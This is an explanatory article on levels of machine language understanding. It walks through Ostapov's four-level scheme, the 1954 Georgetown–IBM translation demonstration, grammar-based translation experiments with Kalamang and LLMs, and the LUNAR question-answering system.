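# Levels of machine language understanding, from parsing and semantic networks to perception

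## The four levels, and how questions and translation test them

Natural language understanding is the branch of computing that tries to make programs grasp the meaning of ordinary sentences and act on it. It belongs to computational linguistics, whose practical goals include text retrieval, summarization, dialogue, translation and question answering, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Linguistics* (2014). Programs have done such work since the 1950s, and they differ greatly in how much of a sentence they use. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s, matched typed sentences against stored word patterns and filled in a ready-made reply. Other programs work out a sentence's grammar, look up relations between its concepts, draw conclusions from it, or move a robot's arm in response.

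In *Logical analysis of natural language semantics*, Yuriy Ostapov (2013) arranged these differences into four levels. Level one covers only grammatical roles: subject, object, place, time and other modifiers. Level two adds relations between words, which the program holds in a network and reasons over. At level three the program describes objects, actions and events by type and draws on encyclopedic knowledge, and at level four it also has a robot's senses and movements. The scheme fills only a few pages of the paper, which is not a neutral survey but mainly presents Ostapov's own approach, which he had tried out in a program called LEIBNIZ and places on level three. The scheme can be tested because it connects the levels with the kinds of question a program can answer.

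*Question Answering in a Natural Language Understanding System Based on Object-Oriented Semantics* (Ostapov, 2011) defines understanding by behaviour. A computer understands language if it can turn sentences into an internal representation from which it produces answers to a user's questions that the researcher judges adequate. Simple questions, whose answers are already in the text or database, test whether the program has recorded who did what, where and when. Logical questions test whether it can reason from that record and its stored knowledge to infer something the text does not state. Ostapov's example is working out who a killer is from indirect evidence.

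### One sentence at four levels

Take an invented sentence: "The nurse gave the boy a hot drink."

A level-one program only parses, meaning that it works out a sentence's grammatical structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy parses "Thetis loves a mortal" as a tree in which the sentence splits into a noun phrase ("Thetis") and a verb phrase ("loves a mortal"), and the verb phrase splits into a verb and another noun phrase. A common variant, dependency grammar, links words directly instead of grouping them into phrases, so "Thetis" is connected to "loves" by a link labelled "subject". In the nurse sentence, "nurse" is the subject of "gave", "drink" is the direct object, "boy" is the indirect object, and "hot" modifies "drink". To answer "What did the nurse give the boy?", the program matches the question to the stored parse and reads off the missing piece. It can't answer "Who had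 the drink afterwards?" because no grammatical slot holds the answer. The parse is still useful for translation. German marks the receiver of a gift by case, and the program can work out from the parse alone that "the boy" should be *dem Jungen*.

Grammatical roles are easy to confuse with thematic roles, the parts that people and things play in an event. Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Is a Process*, compare "Fred gave Maria a book" with "Fred gave a book to Maria". Maria is the recipient in both, but her name is an object of the verb in the first and of the preposition in the second. Thematic roles also stay the same when the verb changes from "give" to "hand" or "pass". Ostapov blurs the distinction by using "subject" for both the word in the sentence and whoever performs the action.

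At level two the program stores the sentence in a semantic network, a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose labelled links are relations between them. Some links come from the sentence and record, for example, that this nurse gave this drink. Others record how words are related in general. WordNet, a widely used database of English words, links synonyms, opposites, parts to wholes, and kinds to broader categories, such as "maple" to "tree". With a rule that whoever receives a thing then has it, the program can infer that the boy had the drink. With a link from "nurse" to "medical worker", it can also infer that a medical worker gave him something.

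The network also helps with word-sense disambiguation, which is choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word that fits its context. Spanish uses *caliente* for a hot drink and *picante* for a hot sauce, and a link between drinks and temperature would favour *caliente*. But the network has no information about whether the drink could burn the boy's mouth unless a programmer has written a rule about hot liquids. This is roughly Ostapov's complaint about level two, that the program has too little of the meaning of actions and objects, and that what it has is mostly in its inference rules.

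Level three replaces the bare nodes with forms to fill in. Ostapov's form for a person has slots for sex, age, profession, place of birth and so on. The form for an action has slots for the doer, the thing acted on, the time, the purpose and the cause. Another slot holds one of a short list of action types adapted from the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues, such as INGEST (taking something into the body) or PROPEL (applying force to an object). Changes are represented as movement along scales. For example, the dictionary entry for "shoot", in the sense of killing, moves the victim from +50 to −100 on a scale of health. A knowledge base behind the forms explains words using other words, for example that a doctor examines a person, determines a disease and prescribes a medicine. A similar entry for hot liquids would answer the question about the burnt mouth. The slot for sex matters in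 French, where a nurse is either *infirmier* or *infirmière*. The program can fill that slot if an earlier sentence said that the nurse was a woman, but the slot stays empty if no sentence gave the nurse's sex.

Levels two and three are not sharply separated. Ostapov also calls the level-three representation a semantic network, with typed nodes, and a patient programmer could write the rule about hot liquids into a level-two system. The levels differ more in where the knowledge is stored and how easily it can be extended than in which questions a program could ever answer.

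Level four adds grounding, the connection through perception or action between a word and what it refers to. Without grounding, a program can explain words only with other words, which is known as the symbol grounding problem. Ostapov imagines a robot that learns basic words by being shown things and the rest through verbal definitions. Such a robot could find the hot cup on a table, hand it over, and see whether the nurse is a man or a woman before choosing the French noun. Ostapov admits that the robot still could not understand "good", "beauty", "love" and "truth", so it presumably couldn't tell whether the nurse was kind.

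| Level | What the program represents | A question it can answer | One it cannot | A translation choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | "Nurse" as subject of "gave", "drink" as direct object, "boy" as indirect object | What did the nurse give the boy? | Who had the drink afterwards? | Can put "the boy" into the right German case; cannot choose between Spanish *caliente* and *picante* |
| Two | Linked concepts, with rules such as "whoever receives a thing then has it" | Who had the drink afterwards? | Could the drink burn the boy's mouth? (unless someone has written that rule) | Can choose *caliente* for "hot"; cannot choose the French noun for "nurse" |
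| Three | A typed record for each person, thing and action, plus general knowledge of nurses and hot liquids | Could the drink burn the boy's mouth? | Which cup on this table is the hot one? | Can choose *infirmier* or *infirmière* if earlier text gives the nurse's sex |
| Four | The same records, tied to images, temperature readings and movements | Which cup on this table is the hot one? | Was the nurse kind? | Can choose the French noun by looking at the nurse |

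Language models fit this table badly. Ostapov sorts programs into levels by their parts, such as a parser, a network of concepts or a knowledge base. A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from their context, and nobody builds these parts into it. Any equivalent it has is spread over millions or billions of numerical weights and can't be inspected from outside as a separate part, so the obvious way to place a language model is to see which questions and translations it gets right.

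### Other ways of ranking programs

Textbooks usually divide the study of language into syntax (how words combine), semantics (what sentences mean) and pragmatics (what people do with them). Level one is syntax, levels two and three are both semantics, and level four has no counterpart in the textbook division. No level covers pragmatics, which Ostapov explicitly sets aside to deal only with the facts that a sentence describes. The levels therefore don't distinguish between the uses of a sentence such as "The nurse gave the boy a hot drink", which might be a report, a reassurance to a worried parent, or a reproach to a nurse who had orders to give him nothing. Dialogue programs need to tell these apart, and Blaha and colleagues include recognizing such "speech acts" among the things a conversational system has to do.

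Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, rank systems by what they learn from. They define five "world scopes": a small curated corpus, the internet, perception, physical action ("embodiment"), and social life. They illustrate the first four by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. From a small corpus, a system can learn little more than that all three words are common nouns for things people hold. Internet text may add that oranges and baseballs roll. A system with vision may learn how easily each object deforms, but will probably misjudge the force involved. A system that has handled all three can learn that both answers are good, since an orange has the weight and texture of a baseball, and a peel and edible flesh like a banana. These are predictions that Bisk and colleagues did not test.

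The two rankings match only at the top, where perception and embodiment together make up Ostapov's level four. Lower down they measure different things. A hand-built level-three program such as LEIBNIZ has not learned from any corpus. A language model trained on the whole internet and nothing else stays in the second scope no matter how many logical questions it answers. The social scope covers some of what Ostapov leaves to pragmatics.

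### Does a higher level need the lower ones?

Both schemes assume that each level builds on the ones below it. Ostapov's level-three forms start from a parse, and the level-four robot still works out grammatical roles. Bisk and colleagues write their scopes as sets, each contained in the next, and add that a system does not belong to the perception scope if it can succeed at its task without perceiving anything.

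There are exceptions. A robot that fetches the right cup on hearing "hot" and "cup", in either order, has some of level four but no grammar. Language models may be another exception, since they answer logical questions even though nobody built the lower levels first. They may have acquired something equivalent in training, but that needs to be shown.

Evidence from the human brain only partly supports treating the levels as a ladder. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, propose that the brain's language areas build a shallow representation of a sentence and sometimes pass it to regions that deal with objects, places, other minds, perception and movement. The language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog, which suggests that checking a sentence against the world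 happens elsewhere. This sequence resembles a ladder, but severe damage to the language areas can leave a person's grasp of concepts intact. On this account, people need the lower level to get from a sentence to their knowledge of the world, but not to have that knowledge. The proposal is still a hypothesis, and some experiments that seemed to show sensory and motor regions at work during reading have failed to replicate.

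### Do right answers show understanding?

Ostapov's 2011 definition equates understanding with giving adequate answers. The standard objection is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives correct answers to Chinese questions. Searle concluded that the person does not understand Chinese and that no digital computer understands language either. Ostapov accepts that carrying out an algorithm does not prove understanding, but replies that a level-four robot arrives at the meaning of a word as a person does, by recognizing objects and performing actions. This reply is hard to reconcile with the 2011 definition, under which how the robot arrives at meaning should not matter. If it does matter, a program on levels one to three could answer every question correctly and still not understand language.

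Whether or not Searle is right, a program can in practice pass a test without the ability the test is supposed to measure. In a restricted version of Turing's imitation game, judges had five minutes and a limited set of topics. The first winner had picked "whimsical conversation" as its topic, where an odd reply does little to show that the speaker is a program. Blaha and colleagues argue that no single test is enough, and that researchers should keep changing the question until the answers go wrong. With the nurse sentence, researchers could swap the roles, so that the boy gives the nurse a hot drink, and ask again who gave it. A program that relies on what nurses typically do will still answer "the nurse".

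A model's failures also need careful interpretation, because they can soon become outdated. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could not reliably add or subtract to work out the age of a person in a passage, and Blaha and colleagues cited this as a sign that it could not reason about what it had read. Current models do such sums easily.

### Why translation is a different test

A question demands a commitment on whatever point the questioner picks. A translation demands one only where the two languages differ.

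Ben-Ari, Berry and Rimon (1988), in *Translational Ambiguity Rephrased*, use the example "I saw a man in the park with a telescope". The telescope may belong to the speaker or to the man. Hebrew has a word for "with" that covers both seeing with an instrument and having one along, so a Hebrew translation can be correct even if neither a person nor a machine has decided who had the telescope. Finnish cannot keep both readings, so a translator into Finnish has to choose. Ben-Ari and colleagues used this difference in designing a module for an IBM translation project. A parser finds the competing analyses, and the module checks whether Hebrew can preserve the ambiguity. The user sees a paraphrase only if Hebrew cannot. For "The chicken are ready to eat", the paraphrase is "The chicken are ready to be eaten", and the user, not the system, judges whether this is the intended meaning.

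Emele and Dorna (1998), in *Ambiguity Preserving Machine Translation using Packed Representations*, worked out how a program can preserve an ambiguity in translation. In the German for "we meet the colleagues in Berlin", Berlin may be where the meeting takes place or where the colleagues live. The program stores the sentence once, with "in Berlin" attached to a variable X, and records that X is either the meeting or the colleagues. Its translation rules replace *treffen* with "meet" and *Kollege* with "colleague" and copy X unchanged, so the English sentence it generates covers both readings. Japanese requires one particle (*de*) for the place of the meeting and another (*no*) for the colleagues' home, so the program has to split the analysis at that one point and leave the choice to context or a human translator. Neither program can answer the question of where the colleagues live.

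A single word may also need different translations for its different meanings. English uses "cut" for making the cut for a team, a barber's cut and the cut of a diamond, but another language is unlikely to use one word for all three. The website Translation, Theory and Technology calls this property of languages "asymmetry". Even for such words, a program may not need an explicit list of meanings. The translation system in *Head Automata and Bilingual Tiling* has no such list and chooses words using numerical parameters that depend on the surrounding words.

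Translation is a demanding test of understanding when the target language requires information that English leaves out. *Interactive-Chain-Prompting* (2023) sorts such cases into five kinds: what "it" refers to, how formal "you" should be, which sense a word has, the gender of people with neutral names, and the gender of people in neutral professions. The missing information is often outside the sentence. For example, a French translation should use the polite form of "you" if the speaker has just called the listener "Master Jedi". A program that guesses *infirmière* for every nurse will often be right, so one correct translation is little evidence of understanding unless the same program also writes *infirmier* when the context calls for it.

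Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that a faithful translation should keep an ambiguity in the original if the target language can do so naturally. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which does not settle whose proposal it was. Common scoring methods are poor at detecting whether a program has handled ambiguity correctly, because they compare its output with one human translation, and that translator may have picked a reading. Gain and colleagues tested COMET, a scoring program that receives the original sentence as well as the human translation. For German to English, good translations scored 0.89 on average. Swapping in an unrelated original lowered the score only to 0.85, while swapping in an unrelated human translation lowered it to 0.43. A high score of this kind is therefore weak evidence that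 a translation preserves the original's meaning.

The alternative is to check the specific word that the meaning depends on. Pan, Wang and Biemann (2026) did this in *VIDA* for 2,500 English captions whose Chinese translation depends on the accompanying picture, using a second model to judge whether each ambiguous expression was translated correctly. They tested two recent open-weight models without further training. The better one, Qwen3.5-27B, resolved every marked ambiguity in 46% of the test captions. On collective nouns, which require a more specific Chinese word chosen from the picture, neither model scored above about 16%. Both models can take in images, but this was not enough for them to translate the ambiguous expressions correctly in more than half of the captions. Both are mid-sized, so these results don't show how well the best systems of 2026 would do.

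## Translating with a dictionary and grammar rules: the 1954 Georgetown–IBM system

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University had proposed the experiment to IBM. The linguist Paul Garvin wrote a dictionary of 250 words, stems and endings, and a grammar of six rules, and IBM's Peter Sheridan programmed both. Newspapers across the United States reported on the "electronic brain" on their front pages. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the historian John Hutchins reconstructed how the system worked, largely from articles that Garvin and Sheridan wrote afterwards.

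Earlier experimenters had translated word by word. In the late 1940s Richard Richens and Andrew Booth used punched cards to split words into stems and endings, and wrote down the dictionary meaning of each piece. *The precursors and the pioneers* reproduces some of the results. A French sentence beginning *Il n'est pas étonnant de constater* ("It is not surprising to find") came out as "v not is not/step astonish v of establish", where v marks a word left untranslated and the slash separates two possible renderings. The reader had to choose between the renderings and put the words in order. Garvin's rules were meant to make the computer do both.

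### The codes and the six rules

Each dictionary entry held one or two English translations and up to three code numbers. The first number determined which rule the program ran when it reached that entry. The other two were cues that had an effect only when a neighbouring entry's rule checked for them.

1. Code 110: if the word before carries cue 21, swap the two words. *Gyeneral mayor* becomes "major general".
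2. Code 121: check the next entry. Cue 221 selects the first rendering and cue 222 the second.
3. Code 131: check for cue 23 in the word before, or in the stem if the entry is an ending. If the cue is there, use the second rendering and keep the order. If it isn't, use the first rendering and move it forward one place. This rule turned most Russian case endings into "of" or "by", or into nothing.
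4. Code 141: check the word before. Cue 241 selects the first rendering and cue 242 the second. The preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of", and it becomes "of" after *nauka* ("science"), which carries 242.
5. Code 151: check the next word for cue 25. If the cue is there, use the second rendering, and otherwise the first.
6. No code: print the first rendering and go on.

One of the journalists' favourite sentences was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*, which is Russian written in Latin letters using Georgetown's own spelling. The program handled it as follows.

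| Entry | Renderings | Rule | What the program checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *vyelyichyina* | magnitude | 6 | Nothing | magnitude |
| *ugl-* | coal / angle | 2 | Next entry, *-a*, has cue 222 | angle |
| *-a* | of / (blank) | 3 | No cue 23 before it | of angle |
| *opryedyelyayetsya* | is determined | 6 | Nothing | is determined |
| *otnoshyenyi-* | relation / the relation | 5 | Next word, *dlyini*, has cue 25 in its ending | the relation |
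| *-yem* | by / (blank) | 3 | No cue 23 before it | by the relation |
| *dlyin-* | length | 6 | Nothing | length |
| *-i* | of / (blank) | 3 | No cue 23 before it | of length |
| *dug-* | arc | 6 | Nothing | arc |
| *-yi* | of / (blank) | 3 | No cue 23 before it | of arc |
| *k* | to / for | 2 | Next entry, *radyius-*, has cue 221 | to |
| *radyius-* | radius | 6 | Nothing | radius |
| *-u* | to / (blank) | 3 | *k* has cue 23 | (blank) |

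The printer produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." In the last step, the ending *-u* would normally become "to", but the program prints nothing for it because *k* has already been translated as "to".

Even so, the program never identifies a subject or an object. It has no codes for nouns or verbs and no representation of phrases, and its rules check only a word or two to either side. In the sentence translated as "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and rule 4 chooses between them by checking the preceding word. That word is "compounds", although the subject of the verb is "science". The translation is correct only because Garvin gave both words the same cue. The program therefore falls short of even level one in Ostapov's scheme.

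Before Sheridan programmed the rules, people who did not know Russian tested them by hand. They found the card for each Russian word and followed its instructions until they had an English sentence. Searle described almost the same procedure in his Chinese room thought experiment about a quarter of a century later.

### Sentences made to fit

Dostert and Garvin chose just over sixty sentences, most of them short statements about organic chemistry, and the dictionary held only the words those sentences needed. The selection left out most of what makes Russian hard to translate. According to Hutchins, the sentences had no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and nearly all their verbs were in the third person. Russian has no articles, so a translator into English must decide where to put "the" and "a". Garvin avoided most of these decisions by choosing sentences that needed few articles,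 and he included the remaining articles in the dictionary's translations, such as "the relation".

Even the showpiece of the demonstration, which impressed reporters, was easier than it looked. The computer had to tell whether *ugl-* meant "coal" or "angle", but this was ambiguous only because Garvin had cut the endings off two different Russian words, leaving the same stem. *Ugla* always comes from the word for "angle" and *uglya* from the word for "coal", so with a dictionary of whole words there would have been no ambiguity to resolve.

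According to Hutchins, whether the demonstration was rigged depends on the kind of sentence. The chemistry sentences follow a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes", and with more substances in its dictionary the program could have translated many new sentences of the same shape. The general sentences, such as "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", worked because Garvin had written codes specifically for them. The demonstration showed that a computer could look up words, choose between two renderings and change word order, but it gave no reason to expect a good translation of a sentence that Garvin had not prepared for.

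Dostert was more hopeful, telling reporters that computers might translate important kinds of text within "five, perhaps three, years". He guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The Central Intelligence Agency, through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over the next three years. The enlarged group studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then dropped them.

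### Parsing, transfer and interlingua

The natural next step was to record grammatical information explicitly. A Soviet group that began work after hearing of the demonstration had an English–Russian program running by 1956, with 952 English words and 1,073 Russian ones. Its dictionary marked each word as a noun, verb or adjective, and its designers kept the analysis of English separate from the production of Russian. To translate "much" or "many", the program went through a list of tests. It chose *skol'ko* if the word followed "how" and *stol'ko* if it followed "as". Other tests checked whether a noun followed. Such a rule also applies to words its writers did not have in mind, which was seldom true of Garvin's cues.

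Larger systems went on to parse the whole sentence and then convert its structure into one in another language. The Soviet inventor Petr Troyanskii had already divided translation into three similar stages in a 1933 patent. A person who knew only the source language would reduce each word to its base form and mark its grammatical function. A machine would replace these forms with their equivalents in the target language, and a second person, who knew only the target language, would turn the result into normal sentences. Later programs automated all three stages, called analysis, transfer and generation.

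Transfer rules come in pairs. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, give a small example for English and Japanese:

- A sentence is a noun phrase plus a verb phrase in both languages.
- A verb phrase is a verb plus a noun phrase in English, and a noun phrase plus a verb in Japanese.
- "I" pairs with *watashi wa*, "the box" with *hako wo*, and "open" with *akemasu*.

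With these rules, a program can turn "I open the box" into *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. The second rule moves the whole object, however long it is. The 1954 rules could not do this because they only moved one item past its neighbour.

Transfer rules are specific to a pair of languages, so translating in every direction among ten languages requires 90 sets of rules. The alternative is an interlingua, a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language. Each language then needs only one program to translate into the interlingua and one to translate out of it, or 20 in all. John Wilkins attempted something similar in 1668 with a classification of all things and notions, meant to serve as a universal language.

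An interlingua has to record whatever any of the ten languages might require. French distinguishes a polite "you" from a familiar one, so the program that analyses English must have a place to record which is meant, even when the text is going into a language that makes no such distinction. Transfer can skip decisions that the target language doesn't require. Emele and Dorna's German–English rules, for instance, could leave the Berlin ambiguity open. An interlingua has this advantage only if it is designed to leave such questions open too.

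Both designs worked best on texts with a small vocabulary and few sentence patterns. Dostert had claimed that machine translation would need no human editing, and Hutchins writes that this has proved true only in highly restricted domains, such as weather reports. The best-known case is Canada's Météo system, which translated public forecasts from English into French from the late 1970s. In a forecast, "front" and "high" have one meaning each, and a sentence such as "Cloudy with a chance of showers" appears every day with small changes. General text needs a bigger dictionary, which lists more meanings per word, and a bigger grammar, which allows more parses of each sentence. Many of these parses are grammatical, so the grammar can't be used to choose between them. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first full-time researcher in the field, made this a central argument against fully automatic translation.

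The American agencies that had funded the research appointed a committee, ALPAC (the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee), to review it. In 1966 ALPAC reported that machine translation was inadequate and uneconomic, with "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". A main argument was that people had to correct the output extensively. The committee contrasted a text from a newer Georgetown system with sentences from the 1954 program, which had needed no correction, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the 1954 program was built to handle only a small range of sentences. This objection is fair, because the comparison made ten years of work look like a decline when the newer system had a much harder task. However, the newer system's output did still need extensive correction.

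### Learning Kalamang from one book

Programs with hand-written grammars stayed in use for decades, until systems that learn from large collections of translated sentences replaced them. Translation programs for most large languages no longer need to be given the rules. But thousands of languages have almost no text online, and a linguist's grammar may be among the best descriptions available. Researchers can use these languages to test how much an explicit grammar helps translation. The test is fairer than the one in 1954 because the linguist did not write the rules to suit the test sentences.

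Garrett Tanzer and colleagues set such a test in 2023 using Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that has fewer than 200 speakers and almost never appears in the text language models learn from. They gave the models a grammar of Kalamang by the linguist Eline Visser, a word list and some translated sentences, and had them translate new sentences to and from English. Comparing the models with a native speaker would have been unfair, so Tanzer learned from the same materials, reading the grammar for more than ten hours and then translating over several weeks. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, every model did worse than Tanzer, and Claude 2 came closest. In early 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the entire book at once, did much better at translating into Kalamang.

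A grammar book contains hundreds of translated example sentences as well as rules, so a language model that appeared to learn a language from its rules could have been learning from the examples. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) divided Visser's book into its examples (about 18,000 words and symbols) and its explanations (about 81,000). They gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash and had it translate 100 sentences in each direction. They scored the output with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short strings of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

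| What the model received | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request to translate | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Up to five relevant examples per word, taken from the book | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Adding the book's explanations to its examples did not improve translation into English. It seems to have added 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since the whole book contains more of the words in the test sentences. Across all their prompts, the score rose with the share of those words that the prompt contained. This would also explain why the explanations alone, which mention Kalamang words too, did better than no help. A plain word list did better still. A prompt of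 about 800 words of well-chosen examples beat the 100,000-word book in one direction and nearly matched it in the other.

However, the examples also contain some grammar. Linguists print a line of labels, called a gloss, under each example. In a Kalamang sentence about a dog eating a fish, the gloss labels the ending *-at* on the word for "fish" as the object marker. When Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini the examples without glosses, it scored 26.6 when translating into Kalamang. With glosses it scored 33.7, almost as much as with the whole book. Glosses also give the meaning of each word, so the gain may again come mostly from vocabulary, and they made no difference when translating into English. Still, the evidence that the prose explanations were of little use is stronger than the evidence that grammatical information was of little use.

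Other results in the same work support this. A small translation model trained only on the book's example sentences scored 34.2 into Kalamang, level with Gemini given the whole book. For Guarani, a South American language that Gemini could already translate to some extent, adding a grammar book lowered the score for translating from English, from 26.6 to 22.2. Aycock and colleagues also tried tasks about grammar itself, such as writing the glosses. The best prompt for this combined the book's examples with a short list of grammatical features, such as the usual word order. With it, the model labelled 46.1% of the word parts correctly, against 45.4% with the examples alone and 40.1% with the whole book. The model therefore made some use of condensed grammar, though the gain of 0.7 points over the examples alone is very small.

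### Newer models

Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model, and stronger ones might benefit more from a grammar. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* reports a similar 2025 experiment on Manchu, in which the model received only the grammar excerpts about features found in the sentence. These excerpts did not help much either, except with individual sentences.

Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tried to teach the skill directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by rewarding it for good translations of languages other than Kalamang. Each prompt included dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages. The training raised the model's chrF score on English to Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6. (The table uses chrF++, so its scores aren't comparable with these.)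 They then repeated the training, leaving out one type of material each time. The score was 26.3 without the dictionary, 27.3 without example sentences, and 33.2 without grammar.

Grammar again mattered least, but the test put it at a disadvantage because Šnajdr and colleagues picked two passages for each prompt by matching strings of letters with the sentence. This method is reasonable for finding dictionary entries but poor for finding grammar rules, such as the rule for relative clauses. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) avoids the search by putting a parse of the sentence itself into the prompt, in wording such as "X (NOUN) is the nominal subject of Y". Other researchers have returned to something like Garvin's method. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) cites work from 2025 that rewrote grammar rules as executable code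 and got strong results, but this required experts to annotate the rules by hand.

The scoring may also hide some of what grammar contributes. A translation that reverses who ate whom is badly wrong, yet shares nearly all its letters and words with the correct one. Petty and colleagues avoided this problem by generating pairs of invented languages from paired rules like those for English and Japanese. Each sentence therefore came with a correct translation, and they counted an output as right only if it matched exactly. They found that scores based on overlap were far too generous. They gave GPT-5, a model from 2025, the rules and a sentence, but no example translations.

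GPT-5 was almost always right with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. Petty and colleagues present this as a correction to Aycock's conclusion, because it shows that GPT-5 can translate from explicit rules alone. Changing the word order made no real difference. Accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of rules towards the several thousand that a human language needs, and it also fell for sentences of more than about 20 words. Verb endings that agree with the subject led to errors, especially when only the target language had them. When the target language used Hebrew script with vowel marks, GPT-5 translated no sentences correctly.

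Most of the mistakes were in vocabulary. GPT-5 chose the wrong word from the list, left a word untranslated or omitted one. Each word pair counts as a rule in these grammars, so part of the drop probably comes from the difficulty of finding words in a very long list, which the 1954 program did without difficulty. The invented languages are also much more regular than real ones, with one fixed translation for nearly every word and no phrases that could attach to more than one part of a sentence. Petty and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how well these models can apply a real grammar. They did not test whether a few example sentences would have helped with the larger grammars.

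## Answering questions by parsing them: LUNAR

The narrow subject matter that made weather forecasts translatable also allowed a program of the early 1970s to answer questions in ordinary English. NASA had stored chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 Moon rocks in a computer, but geologists needed a programmer to get figures from them. For example, according to the journalist George Johnson's *Solving the Problem of Meaning* (1985), finding the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks required a small Fortran program. Whoever wrote it had to know that the table listed these rocks as "Type A" and aluminium as AL203. In the summer of 1970 NASA asked William Woods, a computer scientist at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, to let geologists type their questions in English instead.

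Woods and his colleagues had a first version of their program, LUNAR, working within six months. It had a dictionary of about 3,500 words. A parser analysed each question, a set of rules turned the parse into a database query, and a retrieval program ran the query on a table of 13,000 entries.

### The parser

LUNAR's parser was an augmented transition network, a design Woods had published in 1970 in *Transition Network Grammars for Natural Language Analysis*. A plain transition network consists of states joined by arcs. Each arc is labeled with what the parser must find next in the sentence to follow it, such as a verb or a whole noun phrase. To find a noun phrase, the parser works through a separate network for noun phrases, then returns to where it left off. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another arc. A sentence is grammatical if some route through the network uses up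 all its words.

Woods added registers, which are named slots that the parser fills as it goes. He also added tests that the parser can run on the registers before following an arc. His example is "Does John like Mary?"

| Word | What the parser does | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| does | Finds an auxiliary verb at the start, which marks a question | TYPE: question; AUX: does |
| John | Goes through the noun-phrase map and returns | SUBJ: John |
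| like | Finds a verb | V: like |
| Mary | Goes through the noun-phrase map again and joins the result to the verb | VP: like Mary |
| (end) | Assembles the registers into a tree | |

For "John likes Mary", the parser starts on a different arc but again ends with John as the subject and Mary as the object.

Registers also let the parser check that distant words agree. A plain network that accepts "The dogs run down the street" will also accept "The dog run down the street", because it has no record of the noun when it reaches the verb. Earlier researchers had dealt with such problems by adding rules, and according to Johnson, some of their grammars had thousands of rules and could take an hour to parse a simple sentence. Woods's parser needed about a minute. It can also revise a register as it reads. In "The sample was analysed", it first records "the sample" as the subject, then moves it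 to the object register when it reaches the passive verb.

### One question from parse to answer

In *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, Woods (1978) follows one question through the whole program: "What is the average modal plagioclase concentration for lunar samples that contain rubidium?" Plagioclase is a mineral, and its modal concentration is the proportion of the rock it makes up. Rubidium is a chemical element.

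The parser rearranges the question into something like "The average of modal plagioclase concentrations for lunar samples is what?" The subject is "average" and the main verb is "is". The subject contains a smaller sentence, "samples contain rubidium", with its own subject, verb and object.

The rules then go to work on this tree. Each rule has a pattern to look for and a piece of query to write if the pattern is there. One of them applies if the subject is a sample, the verb is "have" or "contain", and the object is an element, oxide or isotope. It writes CONTAIN, followed by the table's codes for the subject and the object. Other rules deal with the rest of the question, and together they produce these pieces, slightly simplified here:

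| Words in the question | Piece of the query | Instruction to the retrieval program |
|---|---|---|
| lunar samples | `(SEQ SAMPLES)` | Go through the list of samples, calling the current one X13 |
| that contain rubidium | `(CONTAIN X13 RB)` | Keep the sample only if it has rubidium |
| modal plagioclase concentration | `(DATALINE X13 OVERALL PLAG)` | Fetch the lines of the table that give plagioclase for the sample as a whole |
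| average | `(AVERAGE X11 ...)` | Average the figures on those lines and call the result X11 |
| What is | `(PRINTOUT X11)` | Print the result |

The query is a LISP program, so the computer can run it directly. It takes each sample in turn, skips those without rubidium, collects the plagioclase lines for the others, and then averages them. Woods does not report the resulting average.

The rules must put these steps in the right order. Here LUNAR pools the figures from all the samples before averaging, so it prints one number. If the question had asked for the average in each sample, LUNAR would have needed to average within each sample and print a list of averages with their sample numbers. The order also distinguishes "Every sample contains some element" from "There is some element that every sample contains". Woods considered a simpler design that passed "every sample" to CONTAIN as a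 set, but rejected it partly because it could not express this difference.

Because the pieces combined freely, LUNAR could answer questions nobody had planned for. For example, it could list the minerals to search them, so it could also answer "How many minerals are there?"

### The trial with geologists

In January 1971 Woods took LUNAR to the Second Annual Lunar Science Conference and ran it for an hour or two a day over about three days. Geologists made 111 requests, which went into the computer exactly as phrased. LUNAR understood and correctly answered 78% of them. Another 12% failed because of clerical slips, such as errors in dictionary entries, which the team soon corrected. The remaining 10% exposed real problems in the parser or the rules.

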